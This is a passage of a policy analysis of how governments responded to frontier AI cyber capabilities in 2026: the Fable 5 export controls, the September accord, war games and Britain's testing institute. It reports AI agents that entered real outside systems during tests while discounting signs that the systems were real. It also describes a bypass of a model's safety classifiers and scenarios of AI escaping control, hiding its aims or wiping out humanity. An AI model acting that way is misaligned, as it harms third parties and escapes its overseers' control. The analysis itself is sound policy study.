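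Even the accurate version is hard to assess. Rudd spoke in private, so there is no public transcript to check Warner's second-hand account against. Outsiders don't know how many systems the NSA tested, whether its testers already had access to the classified networks, or whether "broke into" meant taking control of a system or only finding a way in. Security specialists quoted in IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) advised caution for similar reasons.

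The remark shows that the NSA was trying the model on serious targets, and that at least one senior legislator knew about the results by early June. It provides little evidence of how weak the classified systems are. In a fuller version on the blog Virtual Uncle, Warner also said "thank God it was Anthropic", presumably because another developer might have told the government less.

### A contest over who was in charge

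Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in 2021 so that one person in the White House would coordinate cyber policy across agencies. Mythos was the kind of problem Congress had in mind, but Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, doubts that the office was leading the response. The office has 85 staff. Its director, Cairncross, told senators before taking the job that he had no technical background in cybersecurity, though a former director who had one endorsed him.

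Bessent reportedly pushed for an executive order because he thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect banks and infrastructure. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). A White House spokesperson said the two were working closely together. Bessent's urgency clearly benefited the banks, but nobody with the same influence was advocating for water utilities or hospitals.

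President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it hours beforehand. David Sacks, who had stepped down as White House AI adviser earlier in the year, had reportedly persuaded him to wait. Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating with government testers and that the order might slow American developers while their lead over China was narrow. Both points had some force, and Anthropic and several rivals did have testing agreements with CAISI. But neither Bessent nor Cairncross knew about the postponement in advance. Frazier calls this way of making decisions "Governance by Phone Call".

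Trump signed an order in private on 2 June, eight weeks after the meeting with the banks. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), describes it as a scaled-back version of the May draft. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, says it is nearly identical to a leaked draft. Both descriptions can be right if the changes were few but important.

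### The June order and its deadlines

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Members would coordinate their searches for software flaws to avoid duplication and gaps. They would also check what they found and decide which flaws to fix first. CISA also had 30 days to issue new security directives and to help state governments, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

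Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to prepare a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary system for sharing models. The NSA director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and could choose those partners with officials.

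Trump's order addressed several of the spring's failures. It assigned responsibility for the clearinghouse, involved CISA again and provided for early testing. But it did not mention CAISI, which could contribute only through the director of NIST, whom the order required the lead officials to consult.

It is unclear whether officials met the deadlines. According to Transformer, the White House was still working on voluntary standards in mid-July, and CAISI would have a "crucial" role in them.

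The section on sharing models also contains a promise to the industry that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence for releasing a new model. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to require a licence for two new models.

### Fable 5 and the export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Claude Mythos 5, for vetted partners doing defensive work, and Claude Fable 5, for the public. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect risky requests and block the model from answering them. The government had advance notice of the release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the safeguards before the launch.

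The warning that led to the controls came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, whose researchers had found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with White House officials, who told him to call Bessent. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. Bessent doesn't oversee AI testing, but he had become the person to call because he had taken charge of the response to Mythos.

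Bessent, Cairncross, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. According to an earlier Fortune article (2026), Sacks said Amodei refused, and senior officials called the controls a last resort. At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

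An official who understood how companies serve these models would have foreseen that a rule about foreigners would shut the model down worldwide. Perhaps officials did foresee it, since they had spent a day asking Anthropic to take the model down, and the rule achieved that under a law the Commerce Department already had.

### How good was the evidence?

Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that Amazon's technique got Fable to identify a number of software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

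If that is right, shutting down Fable did little to hinder attackers, who could have used a cheaper model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". But CAISI was under orders not to publish, so outsiders have only Anthropic's summary of the tests.

We Got This Covered, an entertainment site summarising other outlets' reports, quotes a senior White House official who said the NSA had verified Amazon's findings. If so, government experts examined the evidence before Lutnick acted. But confirming that a bypass works is easier than judging how much it helps an attacker, and the export controls made sense only if the bypass helped a lot.

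Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a way to make that judgement. They propose to score a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack would still require, and how easily others could find the technique. Going by Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on at least the first of these. In June, officials had about a day to make the judgement, and neither the government nor the companies had an agreed scale.

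There is a reasonable defence of the pause. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable has the same underlying model. A well-informed company had just reported a hole in Fable's safeguards. Officials could later lift a mistaken pause, but they could not undo an attack on a bank. The defence is weaker for Mythos 5, which was already restricted to vetted defenders. Those defenders lost their best tool for two weeks or more, although they could still use the older Preview.

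### CAISI's small part in the decision

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place because this kind of letter did not require one. He denied that a phone call had prompted the controls and said they reflected the department's evaluation of the risks. When pressed on who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026).

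Transformer's account gives CAISI a much smaller role. The office seems to have tested Fable days before the shutdown, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities. But the evaluations appear to have had little influence on the decision, which Transformer attributes to a struggle among Sacks, Wiles, Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Both accounts could be true, since CAISI could have supplied an assessment that more powerful people then ignored. The most important missing fact about the episode is what CAISI told Lutnick before 12 June.

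CAISI had more to do once the models were offline. On 15 June, CAISI and staff from the cyber director's office joined technical talks with Anthropic. Cairncross did not attend, and Lutnick called in from the G7 summit in France, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company. The White House was also losing people who knew the subject. Sriram Krishnan, one of the main writers of its AI policy, was due to leave by the end of the month, and Cairncross's head of policy planned to go.

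On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the rest, 18 days after imposing them. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests.

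OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. It showed GPT-5.6 to the government before launch and, at officials' request, released it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the company did not consider this the best process. Still, officials had asked before the release and did not have to recall a model already in use.

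### A voluntary system with a threat behind it

The legal basis for the June letter was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never before treated access to an AI model as an export. Since 2009 it had issued three opinions holding that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

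Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* observes that the government did not publish the directive, so other developers could not read what had triggered it. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that applied to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the department's policies before paying for more enforcement.

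Another Democrat, Ami Bera, asked Kessler what would happen if the next developer did not come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they ignored the procedure in Trump's order. This threat makes the order less voluntary than its wording suggests. It may persuade a reluctant company to cooperate, but it could also make a company more careful about what it tells officials, since Anthropic had let the government test Fable before launch and still lost the model for more than two weeks. The threat will be much weaker if a court decides that the June letter exceeded the department's powers.

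### Agents that entered real systems

Both the order and the export controls dealt with people misusing a model, but nobody had directed the models to attack in the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI disclosed in July. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real.

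CNN reported that Meta had confirmed a similar incident (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026), and The Indian Express reported that Google had too (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, September 2026).

It is unclear when each company told US officials about its intrusions, and whether it told them before the public. OpenAI apparently took about a week to notice the intrusion at Hugging Face. Disclosure could take much longer. The Australian government learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its health data portals in June.

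The June arrangements fit these cases poorly. Under Trump's order, companies could share a model before releasing it, but the order created no procedure for reporting that a model had escaped a test. Its clearinghouse handles software flaws. The order also directed prosecutors to pursue anyone who uses AI to break into a computer, which is of limited help when the people running the test did not intend a break-in. Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity might cover its own models' behaviour or only criminals who use them, but either way it applied to just one company.

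The response from the administration and Congress in the following weeks is much less clear than their response to Fable. In June, officials had acted on a demonstration. This time a model had entered other companies' systems, yet no emergency order is known to have followed. The comparison is a little unfair, because shutting down a public model would not have stopped accidents inside a company's own tests. An investigation might have helped, but the administration had already dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board, so companies were left to explain their own failures.

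### The September accord

On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, the White House set deadlines for carrying it out. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to the Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

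The summer's intrusions were failures of internal control, which the accord addresses and the June order did not. An auditor who checked whether a test network was cut off from the internet could have prevented some of them. The accord also treats six companies alike, while the June letter had singled out one.

Oddly, companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so each will probably begin by negotiating what its auditor should check. It is unclear whether the auditors will send their findings to the government, or what happens to a company that misses a deadline. None of the deadlines has passed yet.

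### Cryptography: notice before the public

The government heard about December's cryptography findings before the public did. On 2 December the NSA urged the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards. Three days later, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) named no algorithms and did not disclose the companies' methods. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and said the newer standards were unaffected.

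This went better than April in some important ways. The NSA specializes in code-breaking, so it did not have to rely on a company's summary, and British officials, whom the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid. Unlike with Mythos, officials also had something useful to recommend within days, because NIST had published its replacement standards in 2024 out of fear that quantum computers would one day break the old ones.

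Outsiders still don't know when the companies first told the government, so they can't say whether the NSA took two days or two months to issue its warning. It is also unclear how many agencies can meet a faster timetable. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027.

### What still depends on the companies

Officials learned something between April and December. They tested Fable before its launch, negotiated a staged release of GPT-5.6 and warned network owners about the cryptography before the companies announced it. The improvement is clearest in cases where a developer was preparing a release or wanted to handle a discovery responsibly. We have less evidence of improvement in cases where something had gone wrong inside a company, as happened in the summer.

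Much of the improvement could also disappear if a company changed its mind. Under the June order, a developer decides whether to ask if its model is covered, whether to hand it over and for how much of the 30 days. The order also ties the access period to a planned release. The models behind the cryptography findings were unreleased, and if a company kept such a model for its own use, the order would never invite it to share. Kessler's threat doesn't help much here, because officials cannot restrict a model they don't know about.

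After the Fable dispute, Anthropic offered more than the order calls for. It promised early access to its models and safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and a share of its computing power for the testers' research. This help would be valuable to an office as small as CAISI, but it would make CAISI more dependent on a company it is supposed to judge. Anthropic wants the rules written into law and applied equally to all frontier developers.

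| Episode | Warning | Access in government | Decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic briefed officials before release; length of notice unknown | NSA and reportedly CAISI by 21 April; CISA in early June | Bessent and Powell warned banks; Trump signed an executive order | Days to warn the banks; eight more weeks to sign the order |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Government helped test safeguards before launch; Amazon reported a bypass on 11 June | CAISI seems to have tested the model; NSA reportedly verified the bypass | Lutnick imposed export controls and later lifted them | About a day to impose; 18 days to lift |
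| GPT-5.6, June | OpenAI showed officials the model before launch | Unknown which agencies had it | Officials asked for a limited first release | Unknown |
| Agent intrusions, disclosed July to September | Companies disclosed them afterwards; date they told US officials unknown | Unknown | No known emergency order; other responses unclear | Unknown |
| White House accord, September | Followed the summer's incidents; how far they prompted it is unknown | Outside auditors for six companies; government access to their findings unknown | Trump and companies signed voluntary commitments | About three months from signing to the first deadline |
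| Cryptography findings, December | Companies told the government before the public; date unknown | NSA knew of the findings; access to the models unknown | NSA urged a faster move to newer standards | Unknown from first notice; public warning three days before the companies' statement |

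## What have think tanks and war games contributed?

RAND had been rehearsing AI emergencies with officials and experts for more than a year when Anthropic announced Mythos. Such exercises can show officials which decisions they might face and what they would need to know, but they can't supply the staff or legal powers that agencies lacked in 2026. Their value depends on how well the designers understand AI and on what a game can prove.

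### Who studies advanced AI as a strategic problem

RAND has the best-documented programme. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the centre has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, business leaders, academics and foreign partners. It also publishes research on deterrence, defence planning and great-power competition. RAND funds this work with operating income and philanthropic gifts, but its introduction to the centre doesn't include staff numbers or a budget.

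*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), from Stanford University's Hoover Institution, offers a provisional framework for thinking about new technologies before they arrive. Researchers at the universities of Cambridge and Oxford worked with colleagues at Wichita State University in Kansas on a game called Intelligence Rising, according to *Intelligence Rising*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Military colleges contribute mainly through teaching and their journals. A small non-profit, the AI Futures Project, wrote AI 2027, a month-by-month story of how superintelligence might arrive, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

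Nobody appears to have counted how many of these authors have worked on frontier models. Published biographies suggest that few have, though biographies are weak evidence about a whole field. One RAND exercise report has four authors, with degrees in law, philosophy, chemistry and electrical engineering, and none of their biographies mentions building or testing a frontier model. Canada's workshop report has a lead author who used to run strategic foresight at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. AI 2027 is an exception, because its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked at OpenAI. A deterrence specialist doesn't need to have trained a model, but somebody on the team has to know whether a scenario's technical assumptions are plausible.

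### Zweibelson's case against existing strategy

Ben Zweibelson (2026), a combat veteran who directs the Strategic Innovation Group at US Space Command, argues that no conventional military framework can contain or manage AGI. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, his article for Marine Corps University Press, defines AGI as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in every useful domain, which most writers would call superintelligence.

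The argument begins with the risk that a country could lose control of its AGI. A nuclear bomb does only what its designers built it to do, but AGI could adopt new aims and hide them from its operators. Nuclear deterrence relies on leaders who control their weapons and want to survive, so a threat to retaliate might not restrain an AI that had stopped serving the country that built it.

Like Mitre, Zweibelson warns that racing could provoke a rival into acting early. Zweibelson adds that the rival might even launch a nuclear first strike, because the winner of the race would gain an advantage that no other weapon could offset.

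The most unusual part of Zweibelson's argument is "phantasmal war", in which an AI breaks down a society's shared sense of what is real. In one of the article's fictional scenarios, almost overnight, 80 per cent of Taiwanese people stop wanting to resist China. The only clue to the cause is that the remaining 20 per cent tend not to use certain social media or have much access to computers.

Western military thought draws heavily on Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who treated war as a political tool that states use repeatedly. Zweibelson thinks AGI could instead bring about a final war, after which humans no longer fight wars. Zweibelson takes the idea of a final war from the game theorist Anatol Rapoport and calls the new version "techno-eschatology", after eschatology, the branch of theology about the end of the world.

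Zweibelson's evidence consists of invented episodes and other people's books, essays and studies, which is normal for a work of theory. But much of the argument depends on the expectation that AGI will arrive within about a decade, and that expectation relies heavily on the views of people who lead or have worked for AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

The point about early attack is the most useful to a planner because it applies even if superintelligence is impossible, as long as a government believes its rival is about to get it. Phantasmal war is much harder to plan for, because if its victims can't detect it, a commander would have no evidence of an attack to respond to.

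Zweibelson's recommendations are also more conventional than the theory. They include export controls on chips, sanctions, better secrecy at AI laboratories and a lead of one or two years over China. A reader could support all of these for ordinary Cold War reasons, without accepting that the old frameworks have failed.

### Starting from the record

Work at RAND on cyberattacks takes a more cautious approach. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) observes that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategists' expectations. Sulmeyer identifies three characteristics that have kept most of them tactical (useful in a particular operation but rarely decisive), then asks how AI is likely to change each one, and expects the effects to be uneven. Later attacks can show whether this analysis was right, which is a big advantage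 over Zweibelson's method. The main weakness of Sulmeyer's analysis is that it leaves out operations that governments have kept secret.

Another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), treats resilience and risk management as central to competing in AI. On this view, a country would not have to choose between safety and winning.

An essay in Military Strategy Magazine, written in about 2023, questions whether machines can reproduce intelligence at all, as much of this work assumes. It draws on the AI researcher J. Mark Bishop, who argues that computation can never produce understanding, so AI systems will always be prone to stupid and possibly catastrophic mistakes. The essay takes no side on whether Bishop is right. Its examples of failure are now very old. In one, a vision system classified an apple as an iPod because somebody had stuck a label with that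 word on it. The warning against building forces around technology that may stay unreliable is still sensible, but a model that can hack into a bank is dangerous even if Bishop is right that it understands nothing.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND's exercises take two hours and require no preparation. Ten to 16 people usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator, playing the national security adviser, presents an emergency set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the players recommend a response. The facilitator then advances the scenario, usually making the emergency worse, and the players respond again. RAND's analysts later review the notes to identify the judgements players struggled to make and the capabilities and plans they wished they had.

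The method can be repeated often. Around the time RAND published its first results in October 2025, Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over the previous year.

In the Two Moonshots scenario, players learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have crossed a threshold that represents AGI and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players in six runs had to judge whether these technical claims were true, and wanted the government to be able to check them.

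Players also disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who expected one wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Better intelligence could settle some of this disagreement, but part of it arose because players defined AGI differently.

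The players in Robot Insurgency, who reacted very differently depending on whom they blamed for a cyberattack, also lacked practical information. The attack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible and have spread around the world. Smith and colleagues report that players in all four runs wanted to shut down vulnerable systems but didn't know which were most at risk, how to take them offline or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors.

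Any shutdown would also have needed help from the companies, some of them foreign, that make and run the machines. Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications networks needed to organise it. Other players could not agree on what to ask of the public. Some were willing to have civilians destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

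Viral Uplift had more participants, with 119 across ten exercises. In its scenario, an AI-generated virus is accidentally released and causes a pandemic while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* that players gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning. The players were less sure whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Better surveillance would be a good investment even if AI added little to the danger, because it also detects natural outbreaks.

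RAND has also run table-top exercises in Europe, working with Britain's AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company means admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset.

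The officials had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT themselves and depended on the developer's account of the risks. They also had no agreed threshold for declaring a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. American officials also lacked an agreed scale when they judged Fable 5. In the second half of the exercise, a rival company released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government lost the influence it had through its own developer.

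### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is more like a board game. Players lead governments and AI companies and divide limited resources between making AI more capable and making it safer. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on the experience of people who facilitated 43 games over four years. They conclude that AI races are destabilising in the game and that international cooperation is crucial.

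TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 players, including former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which the moderator said made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. In the turn when human-level AI came within reach, nobody spent anything on safety research. In the game's 2027, one team released a powerful model without being sure it was safe, and the model improved itself, escaped and wiped out humanity.

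The players' choice to race is some evidence of how informed people behave when they distrust each other and expect a huge prize. The extinction is a different kind of evidence because it also depended on the game's rules. As TIME points out, the game's makers believe that very powerful AI will probably arrive within a few years and be dangerous, and they built this belief into the rules. If the rules had required little or no safety research, the same players might have survived. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) therefore goes too far in reporting that the project "validates growing alarm" about reckless competition.

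The makers admit that their game is a flawed tool for prediction. Ross Gruetzemacher, who moderated in Paris, hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". The game may do this very well, but an official whose game ends in catastrophe may also come away too confident in the designers' assumptions.

### Canada's workshop and the US government's own exercises

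Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), an Ontario think tank. The roughly 30 participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, set out the five versions of 2030 that they discussed:

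- AI stops improving, but people keep adopting it.
- AI comes close to human level, and society depends on it too much.
- Two or more superintelligences compete, each under human control.
- One country or company controls the only superintelligence.
- A superintelligence escapes human control.

Even the mildest scenario worried participants, because criminals and hostile states could do much more with existing AI once they had learned to use it. The more extreme scenarios left participants with few options. The group that imagined China owning the only superintelligence saw no benefits. Participants regarded the United States as an ally and hoped it would develop superintelligence first. When asked what would happen if American politics changed the alliance, some said the pragmatic course was "to hope to be on their good side".

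The group discussing a superintelligence outside human control considered destroying electronics around the world with electromagnetic pulses, and recognised that this would cause mass starvation. Many participants thought the best response was an international agreement to prevent anyone from building such an AI, but Canada can't achieve that alone.

In the closing session, participants called for early warning, a dedicated government office for advanced AI, and prepared responses to particular advances in capability. One participant asked which objective measures to watch. Cass-Beggs and da Mota record no agreed answer, so officials following these recommendations still wouldn't know when to act.

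Several participants in the CIGI workshop said it was the first time people from such different fields had discussed the subject together. Those contacts may have been the workshop's most immediate benefit. CIGI published the workshop report at least nine months later, although the report said AGI might be only one or two years away.

The US government has run its own exercises, with fewer public results. Jake Sullivan told TIME that in 2022, when he was national security adviser, he began a classified process to prepare for AGI. Officials from the Defense, State, Energy and Commerce departments, among others, met in the White House Situation Room and tried to anticipate how the United States and China would act in an AI race. It is unclear what they concluded or whether any of their plans survived the change of administration.

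Breaking Defense reports that the US Army has also rehearsed a cyberwar set in 2027, with Cyber Command and executives from 14 technology companies. The enemy's AI kept adapting its attacks to the Army's defences, arguably faster than human defenders could respond. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's cyber adviser, said afterwards that commanders might accept less human involvement in wartime than in peacetime.

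### What a game can prove

War games are best at exposing missing procedures and confusion over roles. When senior officials in a game ask for a threshold, a list or a legal power and nobody in the room knows of one, either it doesn't exist or the people who would need it haven't heard of it. Both problems are worth fixing before an emergency.

This inference depends on who was playing. Only 17 of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency were current or former government officials, and one group of 12 included only one. The other players were analysts at RAND and elsewhere, who might not know about plans agencies keep secret. The European exercises are better evidence on this point because all their players were senior officials.

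Players' wish lists warrant more caution, because nobody in a two-hour game has to cancel something else to fund a new AI analysis team, and the game doesn't show whether the team would have helped. Smith and colleagues plan to give some future players the ability to trace a cyberattack quickly. Comparing those players' decisions with those of earlier groups would come closer to an experiment.

War games cannot show how likely a crisis is, because their designers choose what happens. RAND's team, for example, chose to emphasise loss of control in Robot Insurgency because of how large the danger could be. Running the scenario repeatedly would not show how likely AI agents are to seize factories. Girven accepts this limit and says the goal is "not prediction but preparedness".

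The exercises could still improve preparedness if agencies acted on them, but there is little public evidence on whether agencies have done so. RAND lists the plans and capabilities that players wanted, and the government would have to write, fund and test them.

### Donors, clients and companies

RAND lists Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among the donors behind its Robot Insurgency report. Several, notably Open Philanthropy and Tallinn, have spent years funding work on catastrophic risks from AI.

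RAND replies that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations. It also requires peer review and makes its staff disclose possible conflicts of interest. These rules should make it difficult for a donor to change a conclusion, but they do less to limit a donor's influence over which subjects are studied. A donor who fears rogue AI can fund a game about it, and officials who play many such games may come to think the danger is more likely than they otherwise would.

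Government money brings a different problem, because analysts may hesitate to tell a major client that it is unprepared. RAND does much of its other research for the US government, including the Pentagon, and the "income from operations" that helps to fund its AGI work presumably includes fees from those contracts. Still, neither its donors nor its clients seem to have imposed a single view. The exercise reports are blunt about what the government lacks, and RAND publishes work as different as Sulmeyer's history of cyber operations and a game about a robot uprising.

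CIGI has received support from the governments of Canada and Ontario and from its founder, the businessman Jim Balsillie. It describes itself as independent and non-partisan. Its Global AI Risks Initiative, which ran the Ottawa workshop, exists to promote international governance of AI. The workshop report recommends many such measures, including preventing anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. Participants could comment on a draft, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota say the final text does not necessarily reflect all their views, so the report can't be taken as the opinion of Canada's intelligence officials.

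All these institutes also depend on AI companies for information. Outsiders know what a company publishes, what former employees say and what they can learn by using its released models. Inviting company staff to a war game makes it more realistic, but those staff may be the only people present who can say what is technically possible, and their employer has an interest in what they say.

### The comparison with early nuclear strategy

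Because of RAND's history, its work on AI can be compared with that of the civilians who developed nuclear strategy after 1945. RAND began in 1946 as a research project for the US Army Air Forces. In the early 1950s, a RAND team led by Albert Wohlstetter used classified information about bombers, bases and Soviet forces to study how the Air Force should position its planes. The team found that a surprise attack could destroy many of the planes at their overseas bases, and the Air Force changed its plans.

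An analyst doing similar work on frontier AI would need to know what unreleased models can do, how they behave in internal tests and how well companies protect them from theft. In Wohlstetter's time, the government had the equivalent data and could share it with cleared analysts. Now a clearance helps only if a company has already shared the information with the government. The gap could become more serious if companies reach AGI before any government does, a possibility that The Washington Times (2025) raised in its report on Mitre's Senate testimony.

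The comparison is less discouraging for broader ideas. Bernard Brodie was at Yale, not RAND, when he argued in 1946 that the main purpose of armed forces would now be to prevent wars. He reached this founding idea of deterrence without access to a stream of secret studies. Scholars today can likewise use public information to work out how a government might react to a rival's progress, or who should have the authority to shut down a data centre.

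Nuclear strategists had never seen a war between two nuclear powers, so they also used games and scenarios to imagine one. But they agreed on what a nuclear weapon was, and scientists could measure its blast, whereas the players in Two Moonshots could not agree on what the American company would have built.

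## Are other governments better prepared?

Think-tank analysts rarely see unreleased models. Britain got round this by hiring AI researchers into government and persuading companies to give them early access. Its testing office, AISI, is usually cited as the example of what CAISI might have been. AISI has far more money and staff than CAISI, but no legal power over the companies. For 17 days in September and October 2026, it could not count on seeing new American models.

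### How Britain hires its testers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 with £100 million and wide exemptions from the civil service's usual rules on hiring and pay. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reports that it assembled a team of leading AI researchers within three months. AISI says applicants for technical jobs now take one or two skills assessments, such as a take-home coding test, and have two to four interviews.

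AISI cannot match what AI companies pay. According to its 2025 job advertisements, most technical offers were between £65,000 and £145,000, plus a pension contribution of almost 29 per cent of base salary. The top of that range is almost exactly the 2025 cap on ordinary American federal salaries, at about $195,000 using the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. So pay alone probably doesn't explain why AISI has recruited more successfully than CAISI. It helps that technology salaries are lower in London than in California, and that AISI had the money to create the jobs.

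Some familiar obstacles remain. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes rigid promotion structures that frustrate staff. Security clearance can also be slow, and experts who haven't lived in Britain for long may be unable to share what they know in classified meetings.

AISI's staff have unusually close links to the people who would use their findings. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, also advises the prime minister on AI. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, though Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were running the institute by November 2026. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on defending their networks. These links mean a worrying test result can reach the prime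 minister or network defenders quickly. In the Fable 5 case, by contrast, the warning reached the US Treasury through a phone call from Amazon's chief executive.

### Does AISI have six times CAISI's money?

Transformer reported in July 2026 that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Official British figures support both claims. AISI gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, or about $89 million, which is 5.9 times CAISI's $15 million. If CAISI now has only $10 million, the ratio is nearly nine.

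AISI has more than 100 technical staff, while CAISI has 20 to 30 employees in total. Even without counting its policy and operations staff, AISI is at least three to five times as large.

The ratio is only a rough comparison of the budgets. AISI tests models, but it also spends some of its money on research grants to people outside government. It has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, and it is unclear how much of that computing it would otherwise have to buy.

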